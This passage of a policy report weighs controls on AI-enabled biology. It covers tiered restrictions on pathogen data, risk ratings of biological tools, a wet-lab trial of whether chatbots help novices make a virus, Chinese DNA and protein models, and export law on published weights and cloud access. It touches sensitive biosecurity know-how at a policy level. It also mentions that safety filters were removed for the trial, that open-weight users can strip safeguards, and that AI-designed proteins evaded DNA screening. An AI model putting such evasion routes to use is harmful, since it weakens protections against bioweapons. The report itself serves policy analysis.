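| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open to anyone |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of who downloads what |
| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that infect people spread and cause disease | Only for approved uses, in a secure environment |
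| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural ones | As for BDL-3, after screening in advance |

In the secure environments, researchers would bring their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY, an English system for studying health records, already works like this. For the most hazardous data, a model's weights would have to stay inside too.

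The rules would apply only to newly created data. A virus genome already in a public database would stay there, and scientists could share data freely about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the definitions, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

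More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed controls on data of this kind, as did the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Pannu also recommended them to Congress, but she co-wrote the proposal, so her endorsement isn't independent.

#### Objections to the tiers

The tiers may be too narrow to work. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model learns about a trait mainly from data that record it, so they put plain sequences in lower tiers than measurements of how viruses behave. They admit that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the framework if large models generalised well from such data. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) go further in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, arguing that large collections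 of genomes may contribute to advanced capabilities even if nobody regulates the organisms.

If a model can gain dangerous abilities from enormous amounts of ordinary data, compute becomes more important again, because processing that data takes a lot of chips. Controlling a small set of pathogen measurements would not prevent this. For now, Evo 2's poor results on human viruses are evidence against the idea, since training on trillions of letters of other DNA didn't make up for the viruses missing from its data.

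The tiers may also be too burdensome. The US National Institutes of Health already screens requests for human genetic data to protect privacy. Its committees can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this experience as a reason for deadlines and appeals. They also want Congress to pay for a shared secure environment so that small laboratories can comply, because environments with enough computing power to train AI would be expensive.

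Other countries would need similar rules, since a laboratory abroad could otherwise publish the same measurements. American controls on cytometers have the same weakness, but the proposal targets the data themselves and covers a much smaller part of biology. The case for the proposal would weaken if models trained only on open data began to predict the traits in the upper tiers, and would strengthen if adding a small amount of restricted data reliably produced a large jump in dangerous abilities.

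### How many biological tools look dangerous

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, have tried to rate biological tools by risk directly. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a RAND Europe researcher, describes the method. The team searched the literature and asked experts, and found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. It identified 367 that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of them to represent a range of tasks and designs. It scored each of these on how useful its capabilities would be for misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

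RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a planned successor to the index, reports that 13 of the 57 tools (23 per cent) were "Red", meaning of high concern, and 15 (26 per cent) were "Amber", meaning that they needed a closer look. According to Zakaria, more than 60 per cent of the Red tools are open source, which means at least eight of them.

The team deliberately picked advanced tools, so the quarter rated Red can't be generalised to all biological AI. The 13 Red tools are about 1 per cent of the 1,131 it started with. The score measures potential for misuse, not actual harm. A tool that predicts which mutations let a virus escape immunity gets a high score, but a vaccine developer would want it too.

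The index doesn't rate tools by how much computing power went into them. Zakaria notes that teams with modest computing resources and open data can build many of these tools, which "often evade" controls such as hardware export restrictions. Teams in 24 countries developed the 57 finalists. Plotting each tool's risk score against its training compute would be a good test of compute thresholds. If the Red tools were concentrated among those trained with the most compute, a threshold would be a reasonable way to find them. If they were spread across the range, a regulator would do better to test what each tool can do. Pannu wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, to have the authority and money for such testing.

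Some researchers doubt that the danger justifies much regulation of either kind. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. It described much of the research as speculative and the tools as brittle. The review predates Evo 2 and the bacteriophage designs, so its judgement of the tools is somewhat out of date, but its main criticism still seems fair. A rating of software can't show how much easier an attack has become overall, because an attacker must also get materials, work in a laboratory and release the result.

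Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy. If so, chip controls would play little part in that policy.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best general-purpose models take far more compute than any biological model. They also do very well on written tests. Pannu reports that some now outperform expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory virology.

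Early studies found that this knowledge made little difference to people planning an attack. Peppin and colleagues describe a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, and neither found that a language model gave people a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. But both studies asked for written answers, and carrying out a plan also takes laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive.

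In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.

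The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to show an effect in either direction.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

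Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made no difference, or even slightly reduced the chance of success, but they are unlikely to have made success more than 2.6 times as likely.

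#### How much the trial settles

The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that the models didn't help at all, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

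The participants also may not have got the most out of the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked them to choose DNA fragments. A more practised user might have noticed the errors, but participants who used the models more didn't do better in the cell culture task.

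Hong and colleagues made the work in the trial easier than it would be for an attacker by providing the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the tasks. They also made it harder by limiting participants to four-hour sessions and not letting them ask another person for help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI companies, was one of two funders. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

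The trial's biggest limitation is its age, because developers have released several generations of models since it ended. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A repeat with 2026 models would be very useful. If completion rates rose in the AI group but stayed about the same in the internet group, that would be strong evidence that progress in general-purpose models leads to practical ability in biology. If both rates stayed near 5 per cent, people who worry mainly about chatbots would have less reason to.

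### What developers and outside analysts conclude

The companies have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. By the time Hong and colleagues published it, Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This doesn't mean they found that the models would do so, but a company can decide that a filter is worth having without proof.

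In 2026 OpenAI also announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected developers and government partners access to advanced life-science capabilities under expert review. Trump and colleagues describe it as the first concrete plan for this kind of trusted access in biology. The programme suggests that OpenAI considers some of these capabilities too sensitive to release to everyone, but the company also has a commercial interest in selling to governments, so this isn't very strong evidence of how dangerous its models are.

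Outside analysts disagree about the danger. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) argues the claim in its title. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk and attributes them to the combination of language models and open-source biological tools.

That combination may matter more than either kind of model alone. Richard Moulange, who called compute governance impractical for most biological tools in 2023, now expects biologists to send their questions to AI agents, general-purpose models that can carry out many steps on their own. He told Transformer (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*) that the agent would run a suite of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, focuses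 on tools for biological design and engineering, "especially when used in agentic settings".

An agent like this would partly undo the distinction between raising the ceiling of harm and increasing the number of people who can reach it. Someone who could only describe what they wanted would be able to use a tool that once needed an expert to install it and interpret its output. The tool might have taken a few hours to train on one chip, while the agent took months to train on tens of thousands.

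### How chip controls could reach biology through general-purpose models

The most plausible way for chip controls to affect biology is by making it harder to train the general-purpose models that operate small protein models. They can't stop anyone from training the protein models themselves. The November 2026 limit on foreign data centres allows enough computing power to train the largest biological models, but not the largest general-purpose ones.

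A terrorist group would use someone else's general-purpose model rather than train its own, either through a company's website, where filters and monitoring apply, or by downloading the weights of an open model. American chip controls affect the group only if they make the open models that Chinese companies publish less capable than they would have been. The controls don't limit open models from American and European companies, which can buy all the chips they can afford.

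A state weapons programme is a better target for chip controls, but the evidence from the novice trial applies less well to it because it already employs trained biologists and gains little from help with basic laboratory work. It might gain a lot from thousands of AI agents analysing data and planning experiments, and running those agents takes chips. No public trial has measured this benefit, so it is hard to say how much a state loses when it can't get the chips.

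#### The head start over open-weight models

Open-weight models weaken the route further, because they tend to match the best closed models fairly soon. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and 16 months later Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model of roughly the same class. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which it said performed about as well in mathematics and coding. The delay may be different for biology, where companies can leave sensitive material out of the training data.

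Once a model's weights are public, the compute needed to train it no longer limits who can use it. A user needs only enough chips to run the model, and can remove or avoid many of the safeguards a company applies on its own website. The models in the novice trial date from mid-2025, so open-weight models with similar knowledge of biology are probably available by now. If the trial models gave novices only modest help, the spread of similar models is a limited problem, but stronger models will spread in the same way.

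A delay of several months can still help. Trump and colleagues call the period between a developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its wide release the "embargo window", and argue that a pause matters only if defenders can fix something during it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, could update their order-screening software. In a recent precedent, Microsoft researchers found that some AI-designed proteins could get past such software, which prompted work on better detection methods.

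Trump and colleagues think that reviewing a model's biological risks may take weeks or months, longer than many software fixes take. A four-month lead would allow some of this work if it started promptly. But the developer decides whether to impose the embargo, and chip controls help only by making it less likely that a rival abroad releases an equivalent model in the meantime.

### Which control fits which danger

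Training data appears to matter most in making a biological model good at designing viruses. The evidence comes mostly from two model families, and their developers chose which data to leave out, but several tests gave consistent results. This evidence supports restricting a small amount of new pathogen data and gives hardly any support for a lower compute threshold for biology. A threshold of 10^23 operations would cover Evo 2 whether or not its developers had included human viruses in the training data.

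For existing specialised tools, a model's capabilities are a better guide to risk than its size. That favours testing new tools before release and withholding the weights of the few that prove dangerous. Pannu suggests this for any future model that could design functional viruses across many families. It doesn't require restricting the other 99 per cent of tools or knowing how many chips a university owns. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND has set out nine measures aimed at different actors who could use AI to make a biological weapon, so even people who take the danger seriously don't expect one control to deal with it.

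Training compute is most informative about general-purpose models. It is a good way to find the few developers whose models a government should examine, and it gives some reason to keep controls on very large clusters. But the measured benefit of these models to novices was small in 2025, and a company can reduce the danger from its own model much more directly by filtering answers and checking who its users are. Chip controls mainly delay the point at which someone without those safeguards catches up.

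Someone who thinks that agents will soon make every biological tool easy to use has a reason to highly value the time gained by export controls. That is a reason to control clusters of tens of thousands of chips and the companies that train language models on them. It doesn't justify controlling a hospital's 64 H100s, because the hospital couldn't train such an agent on them and could download one just as easily with a single server.

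## Whether chip controls have held back biological AI in China

Chip controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from building biological AI. Since 2022, these developers have released several biological models that match Western ones on at least some tests. The controls may have reduced the scale of this work, delayed it or made it more expensive, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### What Chinese developers have built, and on which chips

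| Model | Developer | Year | Weights | Evidence about the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 2023 | 100 billion | 768 Nvidia A100s |
| Genos-10B | BGI and Zhejiang Lab | 2025 | 10.3 billion | 256 graphics processors of an unnamed type |
| SeedFold | ByteDance | 2025 | 923 million | None named |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | 2026 | 368 million | Earlier version used Nvidia software |

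Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, report that their protein model clearly beat earlier ones on 15 of 18 tasks. Training began in January 2023, only three months after export controls were placed on the A100 chips it used, so BioMap may well have already had the cluster. The chips may not have been in China at all. The paper gives the project leader's address as BioMap Research in California, where several of the Tsinghua authors were interns, and a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in an American data centre. xTrimoPGLM is weak evidence either way on whether the controls have held back biological AI in China.

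Genos is more informative because it came two years later. *Genos* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a DNA model trained only on human genomes. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer has eight sub-networks and uses only the two most relevant ones for each letter of DNA. About 2.9 billion of its weights are active at a time. With 2.2 trillion letters of training data, the usual formula gives about 3.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly a sixtieth of the total for Evo 2. Using every weight for every letter would have multiplied Genos's total by 3.6.

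If the 256 processors were A100s at 40 per cent utilisation, this training run took about two weeks. With chips half as fast, it would have taken about four weeks. Better chips would have saved the team some time, but the team didn't need them to build the model.

Lin and colleagues claim that Genos "uniformly surpasses" the best existing models on important human benchmarks, but their results are more mixed. Genos-10B beat the largest Evo 2 on 8 of the 12 tests that both could run, several of them by a tiny margin, and lost heavily on two. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting. GENERator is a smaller DNA model from Alibaba Cloud.

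| Test | Genos-10B | Evo 2 40B | GENERator-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-causing mutations | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.721 |
| Enhancers (DNA that boosts a gene's activity), short sequences | 0.855 | 0.776 | 0.818 |
| Splice sites (where a cell cuts and joins RNA) | 0.799 | 0.914 | 0.807 |
| A chemical mark on DNA's packaging | 0.766 | 0.882 | 0.825 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 0.860 | 0.871 | 0.834 |

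Evo 2 covers all domains of life, but these tests focus on human DNA, and the Genos team designed two of them. Genos therefore roughly matches a model trained with much more computing power, but only on human DNA, in which it specialises.

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, in May 2024. American groups released similar open models in October and November, and ByteDance released its own, Protenix, in January 2025. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that Protenix-v1, released in February 2026, was the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 with the same data cutoff, model scale and computing budget per prediction. Protenix-v2 came out in April, according to the references in *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026).

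*SeedFold* (2025) describes another ByteDance model, in two versions. At least one version beat AlphaFold 3 on each of five out of eight kinds of prediction, including how antibodies bind to their targets. AlphaFold 3 beat both versions on the other three, which all involve DNA or RNA. ByteDance tested its own models and took AlphaFold 3's scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

*PoseX* (2025) notes that ByteDance's Protenix uses custom code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so the company presumably developed it on Nvidia chips. Those chips could have been in China or abroad, since ByteDance also uses large clusters overseas.

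Alibaba Cloud has two models. *Generalized Biological Foundation Model with Unified Nucleic Acid and Protein Language* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents LucaOne, which handles DNA, RNA and proteins together. Its training data came from 169,861 species, according to the abstract of *Luca*, a talk about the project. *GENERator* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the DNA model in the table above, which Alibaba Cloud developed with partners including an agricultural genomics institute. In the Genos team's tests, it beat the largest Evo 2 on only one task out of 12. A shortage of chips is unlikely to be the reason, because Alibaba is one of China's largest cloud companies and a model with three billion weights doesn't need many chips. The model is simply much smaller than Evo 2, and Alibaba may not have thought a larger one was worth the money.

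There is no clear sign that any of these developers trained a leading model on Chinese chips, though the Genos team may have done so without disclosing it. Chinese chips can at least run such models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts a version of AlphaGenome (Google DeepMind's DNA model) that can be run and fine-tuned on a DCU, a Chinese-made accelerator.

### BGI and the Entity List

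BIS added two BGI subsidiaries to the Entity List in July 2020, so suppliers need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR. In March 2023 it added BGI Research and two other BGI subsidiaries, because it saw a significant risk that their genetic work would contribute to state surveillance, which China had used to repress ethnic minorities. ByteDance, Alibaba and BioMap were not on the list as of mid-2025.

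BGI Research, one of the two organisations behind Genos, has needed a licence since March 2023 even for American chips that are too weak to fall under 3A090 and that most Chinese buyers can get freely. It has kept releasing models anyway. BGI's *New Genos Models Simulate How DNA Mutations and Cell States Shape Gene* (2026) announced two more with Zhejiang Lab that June. Another model, Genos-m, covers microbes, and BGI advertises that it can read fairly long stretches of DNA on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

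BGI, the developer under the tightest American restrictions, has produced one of China's best DNA models, Genos. This suggests that a listing isn't crippling, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the restriction applies to what exporters send to BGI. BGI can also work on a partner's computers, and Lin and colleagues trained Genos on Zero2X, a Chinese platform for scientific computing. A listing also can't remove the chips an organisation already owns.

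### Signs that chips were short

The best evidence that the controls have mattered is the size of the training runs. In 2023, the Chinese model xTrimoPGLM took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. Genos, a Chinese model from 2025, took about a sixteenth as much. By then, American developers had passed 10^24 with ESM3 and Evo 2. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that Evo 2 used more than 2,000 H100s for several months, with help from Nvidia's engineers. If large clusters had become hard to get in China, one would expect Chinese runs to shrink while American ones grew, as these did.

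But two Chinese models are too few to show a trend, and they are different kinds of model from different teams. A lack of varied data could also explain the smaller training run. Genos was trained on 636 human genomes, and any two people's genomes are more than 99 per cent identical, so even on a bigger cluster, training would soon have been repeating almost the same sequences.

Two details in the papers hint at a chip shortage but don't establish one. Lin and colleagues prepared about four trillion letters of training data but had used only 2.2 trillion when they released Genos-10B. They may have been waiting for chips, or they may just have wanted to publish. In *SeedFold*, ByteDance's researchers write that they stopped scaling up one of their two designs because of "resource limitations and potential convergence issues", the latter meaning that training might have become unstable. ByteDance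 has tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a shortage on this team probably reflects the company's priorities more than China's supply. The controls could still be partly responsible, since a company that can't buy all the chips it wants has to ration them, and ByteDance may give biology lower priority than TikTok.

Another clue is that the Genos team has worked hard to get more out of less computing. In *Beyond Conditional Computation*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) adapted an idea from DeepSeek, giving the model a lookup table of DNA patterns up to six letters long so that it doesn't have to work them out from single letters. They report improvements of up to 14 per cent on some tasks, and say the model performs comparably to leading models while using fewer active weights and less training data. A shortage of chips would be a good reason to do this work, but every developer wants to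 save money, and Xu and colleagues give inefficiency as their reason.

Chinese biologists and drug companies seem to have said little publicly about access to chips. Lin and colleagues complain that Evo 2 needs large clusters and list the cost of computing among the limits of their own model, but they don't blame export controls for either. This silence doesn't mean much, because scientific papers rarely discuss procurement, and a Chinese team that named restricted chips could get its supplier into trouble. Interviews or a survey would be more useful, but there doesn't appear to be a published survey of Chinese laboratories on this question.

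#### Enough chips in the country, but not necessarily for biologists

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), writing about AI in general, argues that the controls leave Chinese companies with weaker chips, so they need more chips, more electricity and larger data centres to reach the same performance. For biology, China as a whole can supply the extra hardware. A Chinese institute would need about 4,600 domestic chips to train a model the size of Evo 2 in 90 days, assuming each chip is half as fast as an A100 and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. That is less than 1 per cent of the 572,000 Huawei accelerators that IDC counted as shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

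In practice, Chinese chips may run at lower utilisation, and the institute would have to adapt its software to them. Even if the institute needed three times as many chips, China could find them if the project were a national priority. The controls can still raise the price of chips and lengthen the wait for them, which probably hurts a university group much more than it hurts ByteDance.

### What a larger cluster would have bought

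If the controls did keep Chinese models smaller, the loss depends on how much better a larger model would have been, and the Chinese results on that are mixed.

Chen and colleagues found that multiplying a protein model's training compute by a given factor tends to raise its performance by a fixed amount. If so, a team with half the computing it wanted would lose the same modest amount of performance whether its model was small or large. The pattern doesn't hold for every task. As xTrimoPGLM trained, its performance improved gradually on 44 per cent of tasks, improved suddenly after a long delay on 28 per cent, and seemed to get worse on 12 per cent. Serrano and colleagues, whose tiny model came close to xTrimoPGLM on perplexity, are more sceptical about the benefits of size.

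Model size seems to matter a great deal on the test of disease-causing mutations, one of the most medically useful in the set. The small version of Genos scored 0.691 and the large one 0.933. Evo 2 improved similarly, from 0.731 with 7 billion weights to 0.917 with 40 billion. A laboratory with only enough computing power to train the small Genos would have missed most of the benefit, though even the large one needed only a modest amount.

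The controls might also affect biology through language models. Lin and colleagues connected several DNA models to Chinese language models and asked the pairs to identify which of 37 diseases a mutation causes. HyenaDNA, an American DNA model, was right 50 per cent of the time by itself. Paired with Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, it was right 97.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as the best pair, which included Genos. The language model, helped by a written description of each problem, evidently accounted for much of the accuracy. Chinese biologists can already get language models good enough for this, so the controls don't seem to be holding them back for now.

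### Studies of the controls and of Chinese science

Most research on the controls concerns chips or AI in general. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China’s AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. A setback in biology would hardly show up in these measures. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the main effect has been to speed up China's adoption of its own chipmaking equipment. FDD replies to this kind of argument that the drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls, which have made it harder. Both could be right, since the controls could have made China try harder to become self-sufficient and still have left it worse off.

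Economists have also found that Chinese companies produced fewer and weaker patents after BIS put them on the Entity List. The finding is relevant to BGI, but it covers everything a listing restricts and every kind of invention, so it can't show what losing access to chips does to a genomics institute.

The closest study of Chinese researchers concerns the China Initiative, not chip controls. The first Trump administration began this campaign in 2018, and it made research collaboration between the United States and China harder and reduced funding for it. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) used Scopus, a database of scientific papers, to compare Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans. Both groups lived under the same Chinese policies, but only the first had American partners to lose. They estimate that the campaign cut the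 affected researchers' yearly citations by 6 per cent, with a larger effect on highly productive researchers in fields that Americans dominate.

That finding makes the effect of chip controls harder to measure, because biological AI is arguably such a field. If Chinese work on protein models slowed after 2022, part of the reason might be that collaboration with American co-authors had been declining since 2018.

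### How to tell chips from talent and data

Comparing benchmark scores between countries can't show whether the controls have held back Chinese models. Even a model that scores well may have been held back. Protenix might have appeared three months earlier, or Genos might have been ten times larger, if their developers could have bought any chip they liked. A model may also score poorly for reasons unrelated to the controls, such as bad data, too few experienced people or little interest in the problem.

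A before-and-after comparison of biology that needs a lot of computing, such as training protein models, with biology that needs little, such as growing cells, could do so if it also covered a country the controls don't target, such as Japan:

effect = (change in heavy-computing biology − change in light-computing biology) in China − the same difference in Japan

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heavy-computing field and a light-computing field each start at 100 papers a year in both China and Japan. In China, the heavy-computing field grows to 180 and the light one to 120, a difference of 60. In Japan, they grow to 220 and 110, a difference of 110. The estimated effect is 60 − 110, or a loss of 50 papers a year. Someone who looked only at China would see its heavy-computing field growing quickly and conclude that the controls did nothing. Subtracting the light-computing field's growth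 removes the effect of anything that changed all Chinese biology, such as a cut in research budgets, and subtracting Japan's difference removes the effect of the worldwide boom in AI.

The number of papers is a crude measure, since a team short of chips might publish just as often about smaller models. Training compute would be more informative, as would the time between planning a training run and finishing it. The researchers would also have to choose the dates carefully, because Chinese laboratories had chips from before October 2022 and could buy the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections between chips, until BIS tightened the rules in 2023. Much of the effect might therefore not appear until 2024 or later. The researchers could account for lost collaborators by borrowing Aghion and colleagues' method and looking only at Chinese researchers whose foreign partners were European.

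Comparing laboratories within China might be simpler. Some universities had large A100 clusters before the controls, while others had set aside money for one but didn't buy it in time. If the two groups had been producing similar work until 2022 and the second then fell behind, chips would be the most likely reason. If it kept up, the controls probably didn't matter much at that scale. Chinese universities publish many of their purchasing documents, so someone could attempt this without the government's help.

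### How large the effect could be

The evidence so far fits a fairly wide range of effects. At the low end, the controls may have barely hindered Chinese biologists, because most biological models are small and good data are scarcer than chips. At the high end, they may have kept a Chinese institute from training its own equivalent of Evo 2 and delayed many smaller projects by months. The evidence does seem to rule out an effect large enough to stop Chinese developers from building competitive models for protein structure or human DNA.

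For models trained with less than about 10^23 operations, the low end is more likely. Genos needed only a few weeks on a cluster that many Chinese institutions could assemble, and the ByteDance models came from a company with plenty of chips. The uncertainty is mostly about larger training runs. A Chinese DNA model trained with more than 10^24 operations on domestic chips would suggest that the controls are now only an inconvenience. Purchasing records showing that several institutes planned such a model and gave up for lack of hardware would suggest that the controls are holding back larger models.

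## Whether published models, data and rented computing can be controlled

A Chinese laboratory that can't get enough chips to train a model like Evo 2 can download Evo 2 itself for free. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do little to prevent this because they exclude most of what is publicly available online. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more power over models and data that their owners keep private, but its power over rented computing is disputed.

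### What the EAR leave out

The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which is the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Software and technology fall outside the EAR once they are "published", meaning anyone can get them and is free to pass them on. Posting them on a public website is enough. The EAR also exclude the results of "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. This exclusion applies even before publication if the scientists intend to publish the results.

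Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) note in their Lawfare essay *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally don't qualify. Equipment doesn't either, so a university that publishes everything it learns still needs a licence to ship an H100 to Shanghai.

### A Shanghai laboratory downloads Evo 2

A genomics laboratory in Shanghai wouldn't need a licence to download the largest version of Evo 2. The developers have made the model's weights available to anyone, so the weights count as published and aren't subject to the EAR. BGI Research wouldn't need a licence either, even though it is on the Entity List, because a listing restricts only items that are subject to the EAR.

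The laboratory can then train the model further in China on its own collection of virus genomes, producing new weights of its own. The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended American jurisdiction to some private weights trained abroad on American chips, but BIS removed that provision in November 2026, as National Law Review reports. The provision would not have applied to an open model like Evo 2.

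American law applies again if the laboratory asks the developers for help. They can point it to a published paper, but unpublished code or instructions are subject to the EAR. General advice on running a DNA model isn't on the control list, so an ordinary civilian laboratory would usually need no licence for them, but BGI Research would. An American who knows that the laboratory is making a biological weapon can't help it without a licence, even if all the material is public.

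BIS could try to narrow the exclusion for published material, as it has done for guns. Since 2020 the EAR have covered files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. BIS could write a similar clause for the weights of dangerous biological models, although a developer might challenge it as a restriction on speech.

Such a clause would have to apply before a model is released, because taking down the original wouldn't remove copies already made. At 16 bits per weight, the largest Evo 2 model takes up about 81 gigabytes. It fits on a memory stick, and a laboratory with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in about 11 minutes.

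The exclusion also has the awkward effect of keeping a risky model's weights within the EAR if the developer shares them only with laboratories it has vetted, but not if it releases them to everybody. This barely burdens the cautious developer today, since BIS has no entry for model weights, but it would matter if BIS created one for biology.

### What BIS can still control

BIS could restrict unpublished weights again by adding an entry to the control list. The entry would apply more easily to a drug company's private model than to a university's, because the fundamental-research exclusion may cover a university model that its developers intend to publish. The exclusion would probably stop applying if the developers later decided to withhold the weights for safety reasons.

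Unreleased data are in a similar position. The EAR already control proprietary information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, and Bloomfield and colleagues give Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin as examples. Most biological data don't concern the production of a listed pathogen, so they can generally be exported freely. The DNA sequence bills in Congress would change this for new synthetic sequences. BIS can also keep controlling specified software, as it does with software for DNA synthesisers.

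A model's answers may count as technology too. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained only on public data can combine that data into new information that may be controlled. If the Shanghai laboratory gets such an answer from its downloaded copy, the information originates in China and nobody has exported it. If it gets the same answer from a model on a server in California, the company running the server could be responsible for an export. Publishing a model's weights therefore removes one of the government's few ways to control what information people abroad can get from the model.

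#### Exports inside the United States

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a company in Boston shows a Canadian employee its unpublished method for producing ricin, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States.

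The deemed-export rule covers knowledge and source code, so it generally doesn't stop a Chinese doctoral student from running her experiments on an American university's H100s. A new control on the weights of genomic models could affect her much more. If BIS classed the weights as technology, as it did in the Diffusion Rule, an American laboratory could need a licence to give her an unpublished model, unless fundamental research or some other exception covered it.

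### Renting out a computer is not exporting it

BIS has long advised that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS (2009) first gave this advice in answer to a question it received in October 2008, adding that the provider was not the exporter of any results a foreign customer took home and didn't have to ask about the customer's nationality.

A provider was still supplying technology subject to the EAR if it gave customers unpublished manuals or unpublished technical advice. It also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere in the world. BIS's rules have therefore covered cloud companies that knowingly help to design bioweapons since long before the chip controls.

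BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) went further. It dealt with software that customers use on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even when the software was for encryption and the users were foreign governments, but said there might be an export of technology. DeButts (2014), writing on a legal blog, thought this completed the guidance on how cloud companies could lawfully serve customers abroad.

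The November 2026 rule regulates the same activity indirectly, by attaching conditions to chips in foreign data centres. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

The 2009 opinion contains a partial precedent. At the time, companies could ship certain computers abroad without a licence if they kept nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS held that this condition still applied when the buyer used the computer to sell a service. But it waived the condition for cloud systems in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using, because enforcing it there was impractical. BIS now expects data centres to keep track of which machines customers use.

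### Whether the 2018 Act allows this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items by anyone, and over certain activities of Americans, such as helping with weapons. A Malaysian company that rents its own chips to a Beijing biotech firm isn't American, and the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the Act, because it regulates a service that foreigners provide as well as the export of chips. BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act makes its claim to this power look weaker, but agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have.

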